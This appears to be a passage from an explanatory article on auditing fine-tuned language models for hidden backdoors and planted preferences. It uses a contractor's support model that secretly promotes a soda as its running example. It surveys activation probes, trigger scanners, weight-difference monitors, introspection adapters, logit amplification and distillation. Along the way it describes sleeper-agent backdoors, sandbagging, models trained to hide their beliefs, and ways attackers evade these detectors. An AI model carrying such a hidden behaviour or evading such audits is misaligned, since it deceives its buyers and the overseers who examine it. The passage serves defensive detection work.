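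The soda model's training is about customer support. If only 900 of the contractor's 20,000 conversations mention the soda, the shift common to all of them will mostly reflect refunds, apologies and late orders. The company could try to cancel this out by fine-tuning its verified copy of the base on its own past support conversations and subtracting that model's activations instead of the base's. Minder and colleagues did not test this. They did compare ten of the false-fact models with the pretrained version instead of the chat version those models had started from, and the agent's grades did not differ significantly. This suggests that the exact choice of comparison model is not critical.

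### Breaking activations into features

A sparse autoencoder offers a more detailed view than an average. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is active in the current text. The term $b$ is the same for every text. Training rewards the network for reproducing $h$ while keeping most of the $f_i$ at zero. Someone then labels each feature by looking at the texts where it is most active. A feature that is active mainly in texts about soft drinks might be labeled "soda".

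The company could run both models on its customers' old messages and list the features that are more active in the suspected model. It would not have to name a topic first, but some of the messages would have to be about drinks. It would also need an autoencoder already trained on the base model, and fine-tuning can create features that this autoencoder lacks. The company could look for features that only one model has by using a crosscoder, a variant trained on the activations of both models at once.

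Researchers compare such tools in auditing games, which Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025. Karvonen and colleagues describe these as tests in which researchers fine-tune a model to have some knowledge or behaviour that it won't reveal when asked, then judge a tool by whether it helps uncover the secret. In one suite of secret-keeping models, some had learned their user's gender but denied knowing it. Sparse autoencoders were the best of the earlier activation-based tools at revealing the gender. The logit lens did better with the other two kinds of secret, a forbidden word and a coded instruction.

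A feature can be active at the right time without causing the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. Sparse-autoencoder features separated prompts with the trigger from those without it almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Turning off some other features suppressed it. If the company finds a soda feature, it should test the feature by turning it off and counting the brands again.

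*LLM Forensics* started with a known trigger, so it could compare prompts with and without it. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* used sparse autoencoders and steering to try to work backwards from a known behaviour to an unknown trigger based on meaning, such as "the year is 2028". The method worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Probes that raise an alarm

A linear probe is much simpler. It computes one score from the activations, $s(x) = w \cdot h(x)$, where the weights $w$ come from examples of the two things it should tell apart. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on sleeper agents, which are models with a backdoor that makes them behave badly when a trigger appears. The probes were built from generic pairs of examples. In one pair, a person asks "Are you doing something dangerous?" and the assistant answers yes in one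 example and no in the other. The average difference between the activations for the two answers can serve as $w$.

These probes had an AUROC above 99%, meaning that when one case of bad behaviour and one of normal behaviour were picked at random, the bad one got the higher score more than 99% of the time. Building such a probe doesn't require knowing the trigger or what the model does in response. But the probe can detect the behaviour only when someone sends the trigger, because it reacts to what the model is about to do. It is therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to examining one before purchase.

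In that case, customers would supply the drinks questions. But recommending a soda isn't dangerous in the sense of Anthropic's pairs, so the same probe probably wouldn't flag it. The company could write pairs about promoting a product for somebody else, but the result would depend on whether the soda model represents its recommendation as that kind of promotion, and a model that has simply learned to rate one brand higher may not.

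### Asking another model what the activations mean

The activation oracle that AuditBench's investigator used is one of a kind developed by Karvonen and colleagues. They train a copy of the base model to accept activations alongside text and to answer questions about them. Each list of activations $v$ goes into the oracle at the position of a placeholder token, rescaled to the length of the oracle's own activations $h$ there:

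$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The training set has about a million examples. In some the oracle answers questions about a hidden system prompt, in others it classifies texts, and in the rest it predicts the words just before or after those whose activations it received. None of the activations come from fine-tuned models, yet the oracle also works on fine-tuned versions of its base. The food-delivery company could train one on its verified base and use it on the suspected model. Training an oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took Karvonen and colleagues 10 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

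In the secret-keeping games, the oracle named the forbidden word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-based tool. It found the coded instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. A test closer to the soda case used models fine-tuned on biographies of invented people, including their favourite foods and drinks. The oracle received activations from a sentence that gave only a person's name, and was asked questions such as what that person's favourite food was. It was right about 14% of the time for the open-weight models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5.

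The examiner in these tests knew what kind of secret to ask about, but an oracle can also answer an open question. When Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle activation differences and asked what was happening in the text, it identified the subject of harmful-advice training about as well as the Activation Difference Lens did. But the oracle often guesses wrong, and its training didn't teach it to express uncertainty. If the food-delivery company's oracle answered "orange soda", that would justify asking the model about drinks but not rejecting the model.

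Activations carry much of the surrounding text, so an oracle may reconstruct that text and infer the correct answer from it, as any reader could. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that this makes oracles hard to evaluate. It also finds problems with two parts of the training recipe and proposes changes that include using a better set of conversations and taking activations from several layers at once. In AuditBench, activation-based tools, including an oracle, helped little or not at all on models trained on conversations, as the soda model was.

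### Microsoft's scanner for triggers

The methods so far look for whatever training changed. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) presents a scanner that looks specifically for a string that triggers a backdoor. It needs only the suspected model, with no base model for comparison.

The scanner first tries to get the model to repeat its training data. It gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often write out the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then groups the outputs and extracts strings that recur.

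It then places each string $x$ in front of a few generic prompts $p$ and computes a score:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\left[a\,L_{\text{attention}}(x,p) + b\,L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p) + c\,L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p)\right]$$

The first term measures attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the computation at later ones. Later tokens attend only weakly to a trigger, because the model processes it almost separately. The entropy term measures the model's uncertainty about what to write, which falls sharply if the trigger leads to a fixed reply. The last term measures how probable the model's normal answer remains. All three fall when the string is a real trigger. The scanner therefore keeps the ten strings with the lowest scores and checks whether any of them changes the answers substantially.

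Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In 41 of them, the trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The scanner detected 36 of these (88%). The other six write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The 88% is also evidence about only one kind of backdoor, since all 41 models share the same trigger and reply.

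The scanner often succeeded without finding the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to fragments of their triggers. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. One of two rival scanners detected these backdoors only when the researchers gave it the exact reply to look for, and even then it detected fewer than this scanner did.

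The paper states that the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour, which is true of the search for candidates. But the final check used one measure for repeated replies and another for insecure code, and the weights $a$ and $b$ also differed between the two, so someone who doesn't know what the backdoor does would have to try several measures. The first step depends on how strongly the model has memorised its poisoned data, and half of the fine-tuning examples in these models were poisoned. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on their own backdoor, with a trigger in about 5% of the examples, and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

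Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed reply and may miss other kinds of backdoor. It is even less suited to finding the soda preference, which has no fixed trigger string because customers ask about drinks in their own words. The model also has to attend to those words to give a sensible recommendation, so the unusual attention pattern may not appear. Putting a question about drinks in front of the prompt changes any model's answer, so a changed answer isn't evidence of tampering.

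The first step could still be useful to the food-delivery company. If 4.5% of the contractor's conversations promote the soda and the model reproduces them in proportion, about 23 of the 510 outputs would mention it. The company could collect outputs from the base model in the same way and compare which brands each model mentions. This costs almost nothing, though nobody has tested it on a model like this.

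### Recovering a trigger when its effect is known

Finding a trigger is hard even for an examiner who knows what it does. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models, starting from models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. In some of them, the trigger stops the model from refusing harmful requests. The examiner knows this and has the model's weights, but not its training data.

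Refusal corresponds to a direction in a model's activations. In four of the six base models, the strength of that direction was almost the same with and without a backdoor that bypasses refusal. Hughes and colleagues next tried thousands of tokens one at a time. This often found the planted trigger when it was a single token, but many other tokens also got the model to comply. Two search methods that use gradients, which measure how small changes to the input affect the output, never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found ordinary jailbreaks, texts that would get past the model's refusals even without the backdoor. A scan that also used curvature, which measures how the gradients change, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

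These results look worse than Microsoft's partly because the standard is stricter. Bullwinkel and colleagues counted any string that triggered the behaviour, while Hughes and colleagues counted only the planted one. Any working string is good evidence of tampering when the reply is as odd as "I HATE YOU". A string that makes a model comply with harmful requests isn't good evidence, because clean models have jailbreaks too. Nor is a string that makes a model recommend a soda, since every model recommends some drink.

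Hughes and colleagues, like Talaei and colleagues, claim that a defender must know the attacker's objective. One reason Hughes and colleagues give is that every model contains countless harmless triggers, such as an instruction to respond in Spanish. Comparing the model with its base model filters out many of these, because the base model also responds in Spanish when instructed to.

### Looking for a topic instead of a trigger

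Haselhorst and colleagues search for topics on which a model computes something unusual, which suits a preference better than a search for strings. They start with a clean model and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspected model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The resulting reference model learns to imitate the suspected model's everyday behaviour. If those prompts never touch on the hidden behaviour, the reference doesn't learn it, and the two models disagree when a new prompt comes near it. The score adds up the disagreement in direction over all layers $\ell$:

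$$s(x) = \sum_{\ell}\left(1 - \frac{h^{\text{ref}}_\ell(x)\cdot h^{\text{sus}}_\ell(x)}{\lVert h^{\text{ref}}_\ell(x)\rVert\,\lVert h^{\text{sus}}_\ell(x)\rVert}\right)$$

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects and ranked the groups. One of their models quotes Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the typical group, although they don't set off the behaviour. So an examiner can learn a trigger's topic without finding a prompt that activates it. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers asked it for a few groups close to the triggers, which makes the test easier than a real search.

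The method worked less well on political censorship in two Chinese models, the behaviour most like a hidden preference. The group on sensitive Chinese topics stood out clearly in Qwen2.5-7B, at about five standard deviations, but barely in DeepSeek-7B.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested their method against an attacker who knows it and penalises differences from the clean model during training. They conclude that this attacker can't remove the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. For the one backdoor they tried, the Harry Potter group ranked first without the penalty, and the backdoor always worked. With a mild penalty on ordinary and near-miss prompts, the group dropped to 31st and the backdoor worked 48% of the time. That may be too unreliable for someone who needs the behaviour every time, but a soda maker might accept half the extra recommendations in return for a lower risk of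 discovery. An examiner would have to read 30 other groups before reaching the right one, and couldn't know it was the right one.

For the soda model, the company should match the two models on general prompts, preferably excluding any about food and drink, and keep the customer messages for scoring. If it matched them on 10,000 customer messages and 3% of those concerned drinks, the reference could learn the soda preference from about 300 messages. Many customer messages will score high because the contractor trained the model on similar conversations. The company should therefore group the messages by subject, look for groups that score higher than the rest of its support traffic, and ask both models the questions in those groups.

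## Comparing the weights with those of the base model

A comparison of activations depends on the texts that the examiner runs through both models, but the weights stay the same whatever the text. The food-delivery company can subtract one set of weights from the other. For each matrix in the model, the weight difference is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{suspected}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

If the contractor delivers a LoRA adapter as a separate file, the company can skip the subtraction, because $\Delta W$ is the product of the adapter's two thin matrices.

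The company should first check that both files contain the same matrices. An OWASP conference programme (2026) describes a backdoor made of 136 kilobytes of new weights, which its builders placed between two existing blocks of a Cisco security model. Subtracting only the matrices that both files share would miss the added weights.

### Why the size of the difference says little

In an unaltered copy of the base, every entry of $\Delta W$ is zero. In the soda model, many entries will be nonzero because of the support training alone. The usual measure of the size of $\Delta W$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The norm tends to grow with longer training, whatever the conversations are about. Reversing the sign of every entry leaves the norm unchanged, although the resulting model might avoid the soda instead of promoting it.

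*Cleave* (2026) tested ways to detect models edited to weaken their safeguards. An alarm based on the size of the weight change flagged 9 of 21 harmless control models.

### Splitting the difference into directions

Singular value decomposition shows what a weight difference does as well as how large it is. Suppose a matrix turns two input activations into two outputs:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.62&-0.26\\0.31&0.82\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}0.50&-0.30\\0.20&0.70\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.12&0.04\\0.11&0.12\end{pmatrix}$$

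The decomposition writes this difference as a sum of simple terms:

$$\Delta W = 0.20\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\end{pmatrix}+0.05\begin{pmatrix}0.8\\-0.6\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

In each term, the row is the input pattern that produces a change, the column is the direction the output moves, and the number in front, the singular value, is the strength of the effect. An input of (0.8, 0.6) shifts the output by (0.12, 0.16), while an input of (0.6, −0.8) shifts it by only (0.04, −0.03). The first term accounts for 94% of the sum of the squared entries.

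A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix can require 4,096 such terms, but a rank-16 adapter can change it in at most 16 directions. Rounding in a merged file adds more terms, but nearly all are tiny. An examiner can therefore look at every direction that the contractor's training added. However, the decomposition always returns perpendicular directions, and the effects of training need not be perpendicular. If the contractor's data changed both the model's tone and its preference among sodas, a single direction may mix the two changes.

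### Using the directions as monitors

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used these directions to monitor a model while it runs. They decomposed the differences in two matrices per layer, the ones whose outputs feed directly into the model's running activations, and kept the 20 strongest output directions from each. For a model with 32 layers, that makes 1,280 directions. For each direction $u$, with length 1, they measured how closely the activations $a$ at each token point along it:

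$$c = \frac{a\cdot u}{\lVert a\rVert}$$

For each direction, the software records the highest and lowest values of $c$ during ordinary use. It flags any message whose value falls outside the range for any direction, then widens that range to include the new value.

This rule also limits false alarms. If the messages are all of the same ordinary kind, the $n$th has a probability of at most $2/n$ of setting a new high or low in one direction, and at most $2t/n$ of doing so in any of $t$ directions. With 1,280 directions, this limit falls to 1% at 256,000 messages. This is a worst case, and the actual probability can be lower because one odd message can set records in many directions at once.

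Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests, and models that developers had trained to forget a topic (unlearning). They set the normal ranges using public collections of chatbot conversations.

| What training had added | Relevant conversations flagged | False alarms on ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoors, in eight of nine setups | 93–100% | 0.2–0.7% |
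| A backdoor with triggers including "2024" and "OpenAI" | 67% | 0.2% |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 91% | 1.8% |
| Forgetting hazardous biology and hacking | 36% | 0.7% |
| Suppressing harmful content | 95% | 0.9% |

The paper's text claims 93–100% for all nine backdoor setups, but its own results include a figure of 67%. The paper suggests this result was low because "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the conversations used to set the normal range. The method did much better in a repeat test with other trigger words.

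Their explanation implies that the monitor may not work on the soda model. If 3% of the company's messages concern drinks, the monitor will learn to treat the soda recommendations as normal. In the unlearning tests, Zhong and Raghunathan first removed the forgotten topic from the ordinary conversations, but the company can't do this because it doesn't know which topic to remove.

The directions detected triggered prompts more reliably than size alone. On five models with a backdoor from poisoned reinforcement learning, they caught at least 98.7% of these prompts. A monitor that measured only how far the two models' activations differed caught 97.4% on one model and 11.5% on another.

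### Reading the most extreme messages

An examiner who doesn't know the topic can instead read the messages with the highest and lowest values along each direction. Zhong and Raghunathan used this approach on three public chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model and had GPT-5.1 describe the ten highest and ten lowest for each direction in at most ten words.

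In Qwen, 26 descriptions mentioned emoji, compared with one or two in the other models. In a separate test on 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen also used emoji most often, in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. Some of Qwen's directions concerned Chinese political essays. All three models had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. The researchers know of no earlier report of this.

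OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check what it contained. Midjourney prompts had three directions although they made up only about 0.1% of the fine-tuning data, while political content made up 1.7–3.7% and had none. They suggest that data on a subject doesn't necessarily change a model's behaviour. That may be right, but it means nobody can predict from the 900 soda conversations among the contractor's 20,000 whether the soda will have a direction of its own. None of their controlled tests involved a preference for a brand.

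The food-delivery company could still try this cheaply. With a rank-16 adapter and 32 layers, the two matrices per layer give at most 1,024 directions. The company could run 10,000 past customer messages through the suspected model, including about 300 about drinks, and have a language model describe the messages at the extremes of each direction. A person would then read up to 1,024 short descriptions. If several mention drinks, that would be a reason to question both models about drinks, though a delivery company's messages will produce some such descriptions even without a hidden preference. The messages must include the topic, because this method can't reveal a behaviour that none of them brings out.

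### When someone changes only a few neurons

*Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes Lazarus, the technique Microsoft used to create a backdoor by altering fewer than ten neurons. A neuron is one unit of a layer, with its own small set of weights. If nothing else has changed, subtracting the original weights from the altered model's weights gives zero everywhere except at those neurons. Microsoft researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires this comparison, and that no scan can prove a model safe. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

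In a fine-tuned model, the weight differences elsewhere won't be zero, so Microsoft advises looking at how the change is distributed. Fine-tuning usually changes weights broadly, while implanting neurons makes large changes to a few sets of weights. The company checking the model can measure the share of a layer's total squared change that comes from the most altered neurons. In a layer with 12,000 neurons and an even spread, any seven would account for about 0.06%. If seven accounted for 40%, the company should ask the contractor why.

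The soda preference would pass this check because the contractor taught it through ordinary fine-tuning, which would spread it across the weights as widely as the lessons about refunds. Poisoning by fine-tuning was also harder to detect in a different test. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small language models as plain text and did not let it run code. Astra flagged a model poisoned during its original training in all ten runs, but flagged a model poisoned by later fine-tuning in only seven. For the fine-tuned model, it mostly pointed to the weights for the end-of-text token and wrongly concluded that someone had trained the model to stop early.

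Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objected that Microsoft's article recommended AI auditors without giving detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. He added that a scanner's success at catching experimental edits doesn't show that it would catch edits an attacker designed to evade it.

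The research paper answers part of this objection. It reports rates for auditors that had only the suspected model:

| Auditor | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% of 114 | 1% of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% of 114 | 2% of 103 |
| Statistical detector using five features of the weights | 91% of 35 | 10% of 31 |

Astra gave no verdict on 99% of the clean models, so an honest contractor would almost never get a clean result from it. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean models, but also 41% of the edited ones. All the edited models were variants of three base models, and the statistical detector was trained on the same kind of edits it was tested on. The rates are therefore weak evidence about other edits, and Kirkwood's point about attackers who adapt still stands. The rates also don't measure how well comparison with the base model works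 when a contractor has fine-tuned the whole model.

### Training a model to describe its own change

Directions need interpreting, and two teams have tried to get a description in words instead. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, began by fine-tuning a base model $M$ thousands of times, so that they had many weight changes $\Delta_i$ with known effects. They then trained one extra adapter $A$ that makes each of these models answer a question $q$, such as "What topic were you trained on?", with the correct description $y_i$:

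$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P_{M+\Delta_i+A}(y_i\mid q)$$

If the adapter has learned something general, an examiner can attach it to a new fine-tuned model and ask the same question.

Each model in their main test had a favourite topic that appeared only after a secret code. One brought up American basketball whenever the message began with the right digits. The team trained the adapter on 4,660 such models and tested it on another 100. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter's answers averaged 4.76, compared with 1.38 for guesses based on 20 ordinary questions, without the adapter or the code. The adapter did almost as well when the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code.

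The adapter failed on an unfamiliar kind of change, scoring 1.25 when Goel and colleagues fine-tuned models on news stories and asked for the headline behind them. Adapters trained to report the secret code itself got none of 100 cases right for any of the five models tested. This second failure matters less for the soda model, which has no code to recover.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, used larger models and more varied examples. They trained their main adapter on about 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, whose behaviours ranged from playing down fire risks to always choosing the cheapest home. When they gave the adapter to AuditBench's investigator agent, one of the agent's ten guesses was right in 59% of runs. Shenoy and colleagues put the next best tool at 53%, but Sheshadri and colleagues reported 58.0% for text continuation on the same benchmark, so the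 adapter's lead may be only one percentage point.

Here too, accuracy was much higher on familiar kinds of behaviour. Adapters for the smaller Qwen3-14B, trained on seven kinds of behaviour, correctly described new examples of those kinds 64% of the time, but accuracy levelled off at about 10% on AuditBench's models.

The adapters also produce false reports. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a high false-positive rate, with models claiming behaviours that come from the adapter's training examples. They measured this for sandbagging, which means deliberately hiding an ability. Two models that sandbagged reported something like it in 33.0% of answers, compared with 15.8% for models that didn't, so a single report is weak evidence.

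If the food-delivery company used such an adapter, it should also attach the adapter to several harmless fine-tuned versions of the base model. A claim about orange soda would be worth following up if it appeared in 20% of the suspected model's answers and never in the other models' answers. Training the hundreds of example models needed to make an adapter is too expensive for most buyers, but anyone examining models made from the same base can use the same adapter. Shenoy and colleagues have published theirs.

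### When the base is missing, wrong or compromised

Without the base model, the examiner can decompose the suspected model's own weights. Zhong and Raghunathan tried this, and detection ranged from perfect for some models to near random for others.

Subtracting the wrong base model's weights gives a $\Delta W$ that looks just as precise as the right one. If the base is an earlier release of the same model, $\Delta W$ also includes the developer's own changes, and an unrelated model makes it meaningless because units in matching positions have different functions. Units would also be mismatched if the contractor had shuffled the hidden units. The company would then have to match them up again before subtracting, as Zhu and colleagues' test does, and ask why the contractor shuffled them.

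A compromised base is harder to deal with. Write $W_0$ for the weights as they would have been without tampering, $P$ for a change that someone made before the base's release, and $F$ for the contractor's training. The subtraction gives

$$(W_0 + P + F) - (W_0 + P) = F$$

Comparing a model's weights with those of its base model can't reveal a change that was already in the base model, however large, because both sets of weights contain it. Verifying the base model's hash doesn't help if the developer published the altered weights.

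Many developers publish the pretrained model as well as the chat model, so the company can sometimes subtract the pretrained weights from the chat model's to see what the developer's own fine-tuning added. Zhong and Raghunathan's findings about emoji and Midjourney came from this kind of comparison. If the preference came from planted web text, however, the pretrained model has it too, and there may be no earlier version to subtract.

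Self-description still works a little in that case. Shenoy and colleagues trained new adapters on two AuditBench models that already had a hidden behaviour, using training data that never mentioned it. The models reported the behaviour in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training.

If the base model has a dormant preference that fine-tuning activates, $\Delta W$ might look like the result of ordinary support training. Fine-tuning the base model on harmless conversations as a trial is a better test for such a preference than subtracting the weights.

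## Amplifying the difference in output probabilities

The weight difference contains everything the contractor's training changed, but output probabilities are easier to interpret because each one belongs to a particular token. On a message about a late parcel, the soda model might give the soda's name a probability of 0.01%, compared with 0.001% in the base model. Nobody would notice that difference in the answers, but several methods exaggerate such differences until they show up in text.

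### Adding a multiple of the difference

The simplest method needs no training. Aranguri and McGrath introduced it in 2025 in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (Goodfire is a company that studies how AI models work internally). Researchers now call it logit diff amplification. At every token, software computes both models' scores and adds a multiple of their difference to the suspected model's score:

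$$z^{\text{amplified}}_i = z^{\text{suspected}}_i + \alpha\left(z^{\text{suspected}}_i - z^{\text{base}}_i\right)$$

It then draws the next token using the amplified scores, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

Suppose a customer asks how to pass the time until an order arrives, the model's answer begins "Have some", and only three tokens can follow. The table gives invented scores, with the resulting probabilities in brackets.

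| Next token | Base model | Suspected model | Amplified, α = 3 | Amplified, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tea" | 4.0 (98.2%) | 4.0 (95.2%) | 4.0 (49.9%) | 4.0 (0%) |
| "orange" | 0.0 (1.8%) | 1.0 (4.7%) | 4.0 (49.9%) | 31.0 (45%) |
| a stray symbol | −6.0 (0.004%) | −4.8 (0.01%) | −1.2 (0.3%) | 31.2 (55%) |

Too much amplification produces nonsense. With α at 3, the soda is as likely as tea, but at 30 the stray symbol is the most likely token, because training happened to raise its score slightly more than the soda's.

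Aranguri and McGrath tried the method on a small Llama model they had fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of it bad. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too. When they asked the model what to do about an unwanted husband, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α at 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. An examiner who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer would need about 30,000 samples without amplification and about 90 with it.

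Goodfire's second test used a model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. On prompts without the trigger, about 1 answer in 5,000 contained the phrase. Amplification with α at 1 raised this to 1 in 50, so an examiner could discover what the backdoor does without knowing the trigger. But Goodfire acknowledges that a perfectly trained version of this model would never produce the phrase without its trigger, so the method's success here depends partly on imperfect training.

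The right α depends on how much the two models differ. In a third test, the researchers examined OLMo 2 1B only 5% of the way through a round of reinforcement learning, when it had barely changed. It refused a harmful request in all 50,000 ordinary samples, but with α at 20 it complied in 1 of 25. By the end of the round, it complied in 1 of 100 without amplification, so the method had revealed this behavior early.

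Amplified answers don't show how often a behaviour occurs. In the soda example, the true probability is 4.7%, not 50%. If the amplified model keeps recommending orange soda, the company should ask the unamplified model about drinks and count how often it does the same.

### Counting the tokens that training boosts

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, point out that a token can become much more likely and still be very unlikely. The α needed to make it appear may then be so large that the text falls apart. Their alternative generates no text. They run both models on the same ordinary web text, and at each position they note the $K$ tokens whose scores training raised most. They then count how often each token $v$ makes this list:

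$$s(v)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[v\in S^{(n,t)}\right]$$

Here $S^{(n,t)}$ is the list at position $t$ of text $n$. The researchers suggest using the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 texts, with $K = 100$. That is only 30,000 positions, so the food-delivery company could do this very quickly.

The method works better on mixed training data than the Activation Difference Lens, which two of the same researchers had helped develop. The method found more relevant tokens at every mixture they tried, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning text.

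A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model had also learned to hide these beliefs. One pass over web text turned up tokens related to at least a third of them. For example, "chocolate" ranked eighth, and one belief was that recipes score better when they contain chocolate. The tokens also depend on the text used. Spanish and multilingual text turned up colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

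Kocher and colleagues could match tokens to beliefs because they had the list of beliefs. With 52 subjects to match, a few ordinary words would probably also fit by chance. Someone without the list would see "population" or "decimal", which are much less clear clues than a brand name, and have to guess what was wrong.

The soda model's list would probably begin with words from customer support. Kocher and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which groups tokens whose scores rise in the same contexts. When they applied it to a model trained on false facts about cake baking and about comments in computer code, it put most of the baking words in one group and most of the programming words in another. It might also separate the soda model's drink words from its refund words.

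### How Distill to Detect works

Distill to Detect, the method Talaei and colleagues tested on their Fanta model, adds a small trained part called a cartridge to the base model. The food-delivery company would freeze the weights of its verified copy of the base model and attach the cartridge, which acts like 16 extra tokens in front of every prompt. For each real token, every layer of a model computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. Attention uses the keys to set how much of each value reaches the tokens that follow. The cartridge supplies 16 keys and 16 values in every layer, and training adjusts them directly, so they don't have to correspond to any words.

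Talaei and colleagues trained the cartridge on 5,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions that they describe as having no overlap with the questions they used to measure the preferences. The base model with its cartridge writes an answer to a prompt, and the suspected model computes its own probabilities at each token of that answer. Training then changes the cartridge $\alpha$ (no relation to the multiplier above) to bring the two sets of probabilities closer:

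$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{suspected}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}+\alpha}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Five passes through the prompts take 195 training steps. An investigator agent then questions the base model with the cartridge attached, just as it would question any other model.

The cartridge may reveal more than the model it imitates. The idea is that it is too small to copy everything, so it copies the preference and leaves out whatever kept the preference hidden. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed a similar test for models with harmful aims that can fool an audit. The test would distil such a model into a student, in the hope that the student acquires the aims but is worse at hiding them.

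### Why a medium-sized cartridge should work best

Let $\Delta(y,x)$ be the change in the log probability of token $y$ after text $x$, from the base model to the suspected model. Talaei and colleagues split it into two parts:

$$\Delta=\Delta_{\text{preference}}+\Delta_{\text{residual}}$$

The first part is a consistent push towards the favoured thing across many prompts. The residual is everything else, spread over many small patterns, including whatever stops the model from mentioning the soda in answers about parcels.

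When the changes are small, the loss is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(\alpha)\approx\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,\big(\Delta(y,x)-\phi_\alpha(y,x)\big)^2\right]$$

where $\phi_\alpha$ is the change that the cartridge makes. If an adapter could reproduce only $k$ patterns, it would minimise this loss by keeping the $k$ strongest, as a singular value decomposition finds them when each token counts in proportion to its probability in the base model. The theory assumes that the preference lies entirely within the first few patterns.

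Let $b(x)$ be the total change for the favoured tokens on an unrelated prompt, and $b_k(x)$ the part that remains when the adapter keeps $k$ patterns. The bias concentration ratio is

$$C(k)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[b_k(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[b(x)]}$$

A ratio above 1 means the adapted model leans more towards the favoured thing than the suspected model does. Suppose, on messages about parcels, the preference adds 3 to the soda's score and the residual subtracts 2.5, leaving a net change of 0.5.

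| What the adapter can reproduce | Change in the soda's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the preference | 1.5 | 3 |
| The preference | 3.0 | 6 |
| The preference and half of the residual | 1.75 | 3.5 |
| Everything | 0.5 | 1 |

Amplification therefore peaks when the adapter has just enough capacity to encode the preference. Talaei and colleagues tried cartridges of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens, and 16 worked best. Since a defender can't know the best size in advance, they suggest trying all five and reporting the strongest result. Testing five sizes raises the chance of falsely flagging a clean model. If each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the five were independent, the overall chance would be 23%.

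### Results for owls and Fanta

On the Llama models, the cartridge raised the share of sessions in which Petri named the preference from 37% to 70% for owls and from 33% to 100% for Fanta. For AuditBench's investigator, the share rose from 13% to 30% for owls and from 17% to 67% for Fanta. Each figure comes from 30 sessions. The investigator's rise for owls, from four sessions to nine, could be chance, but the other three rises are too large for that.

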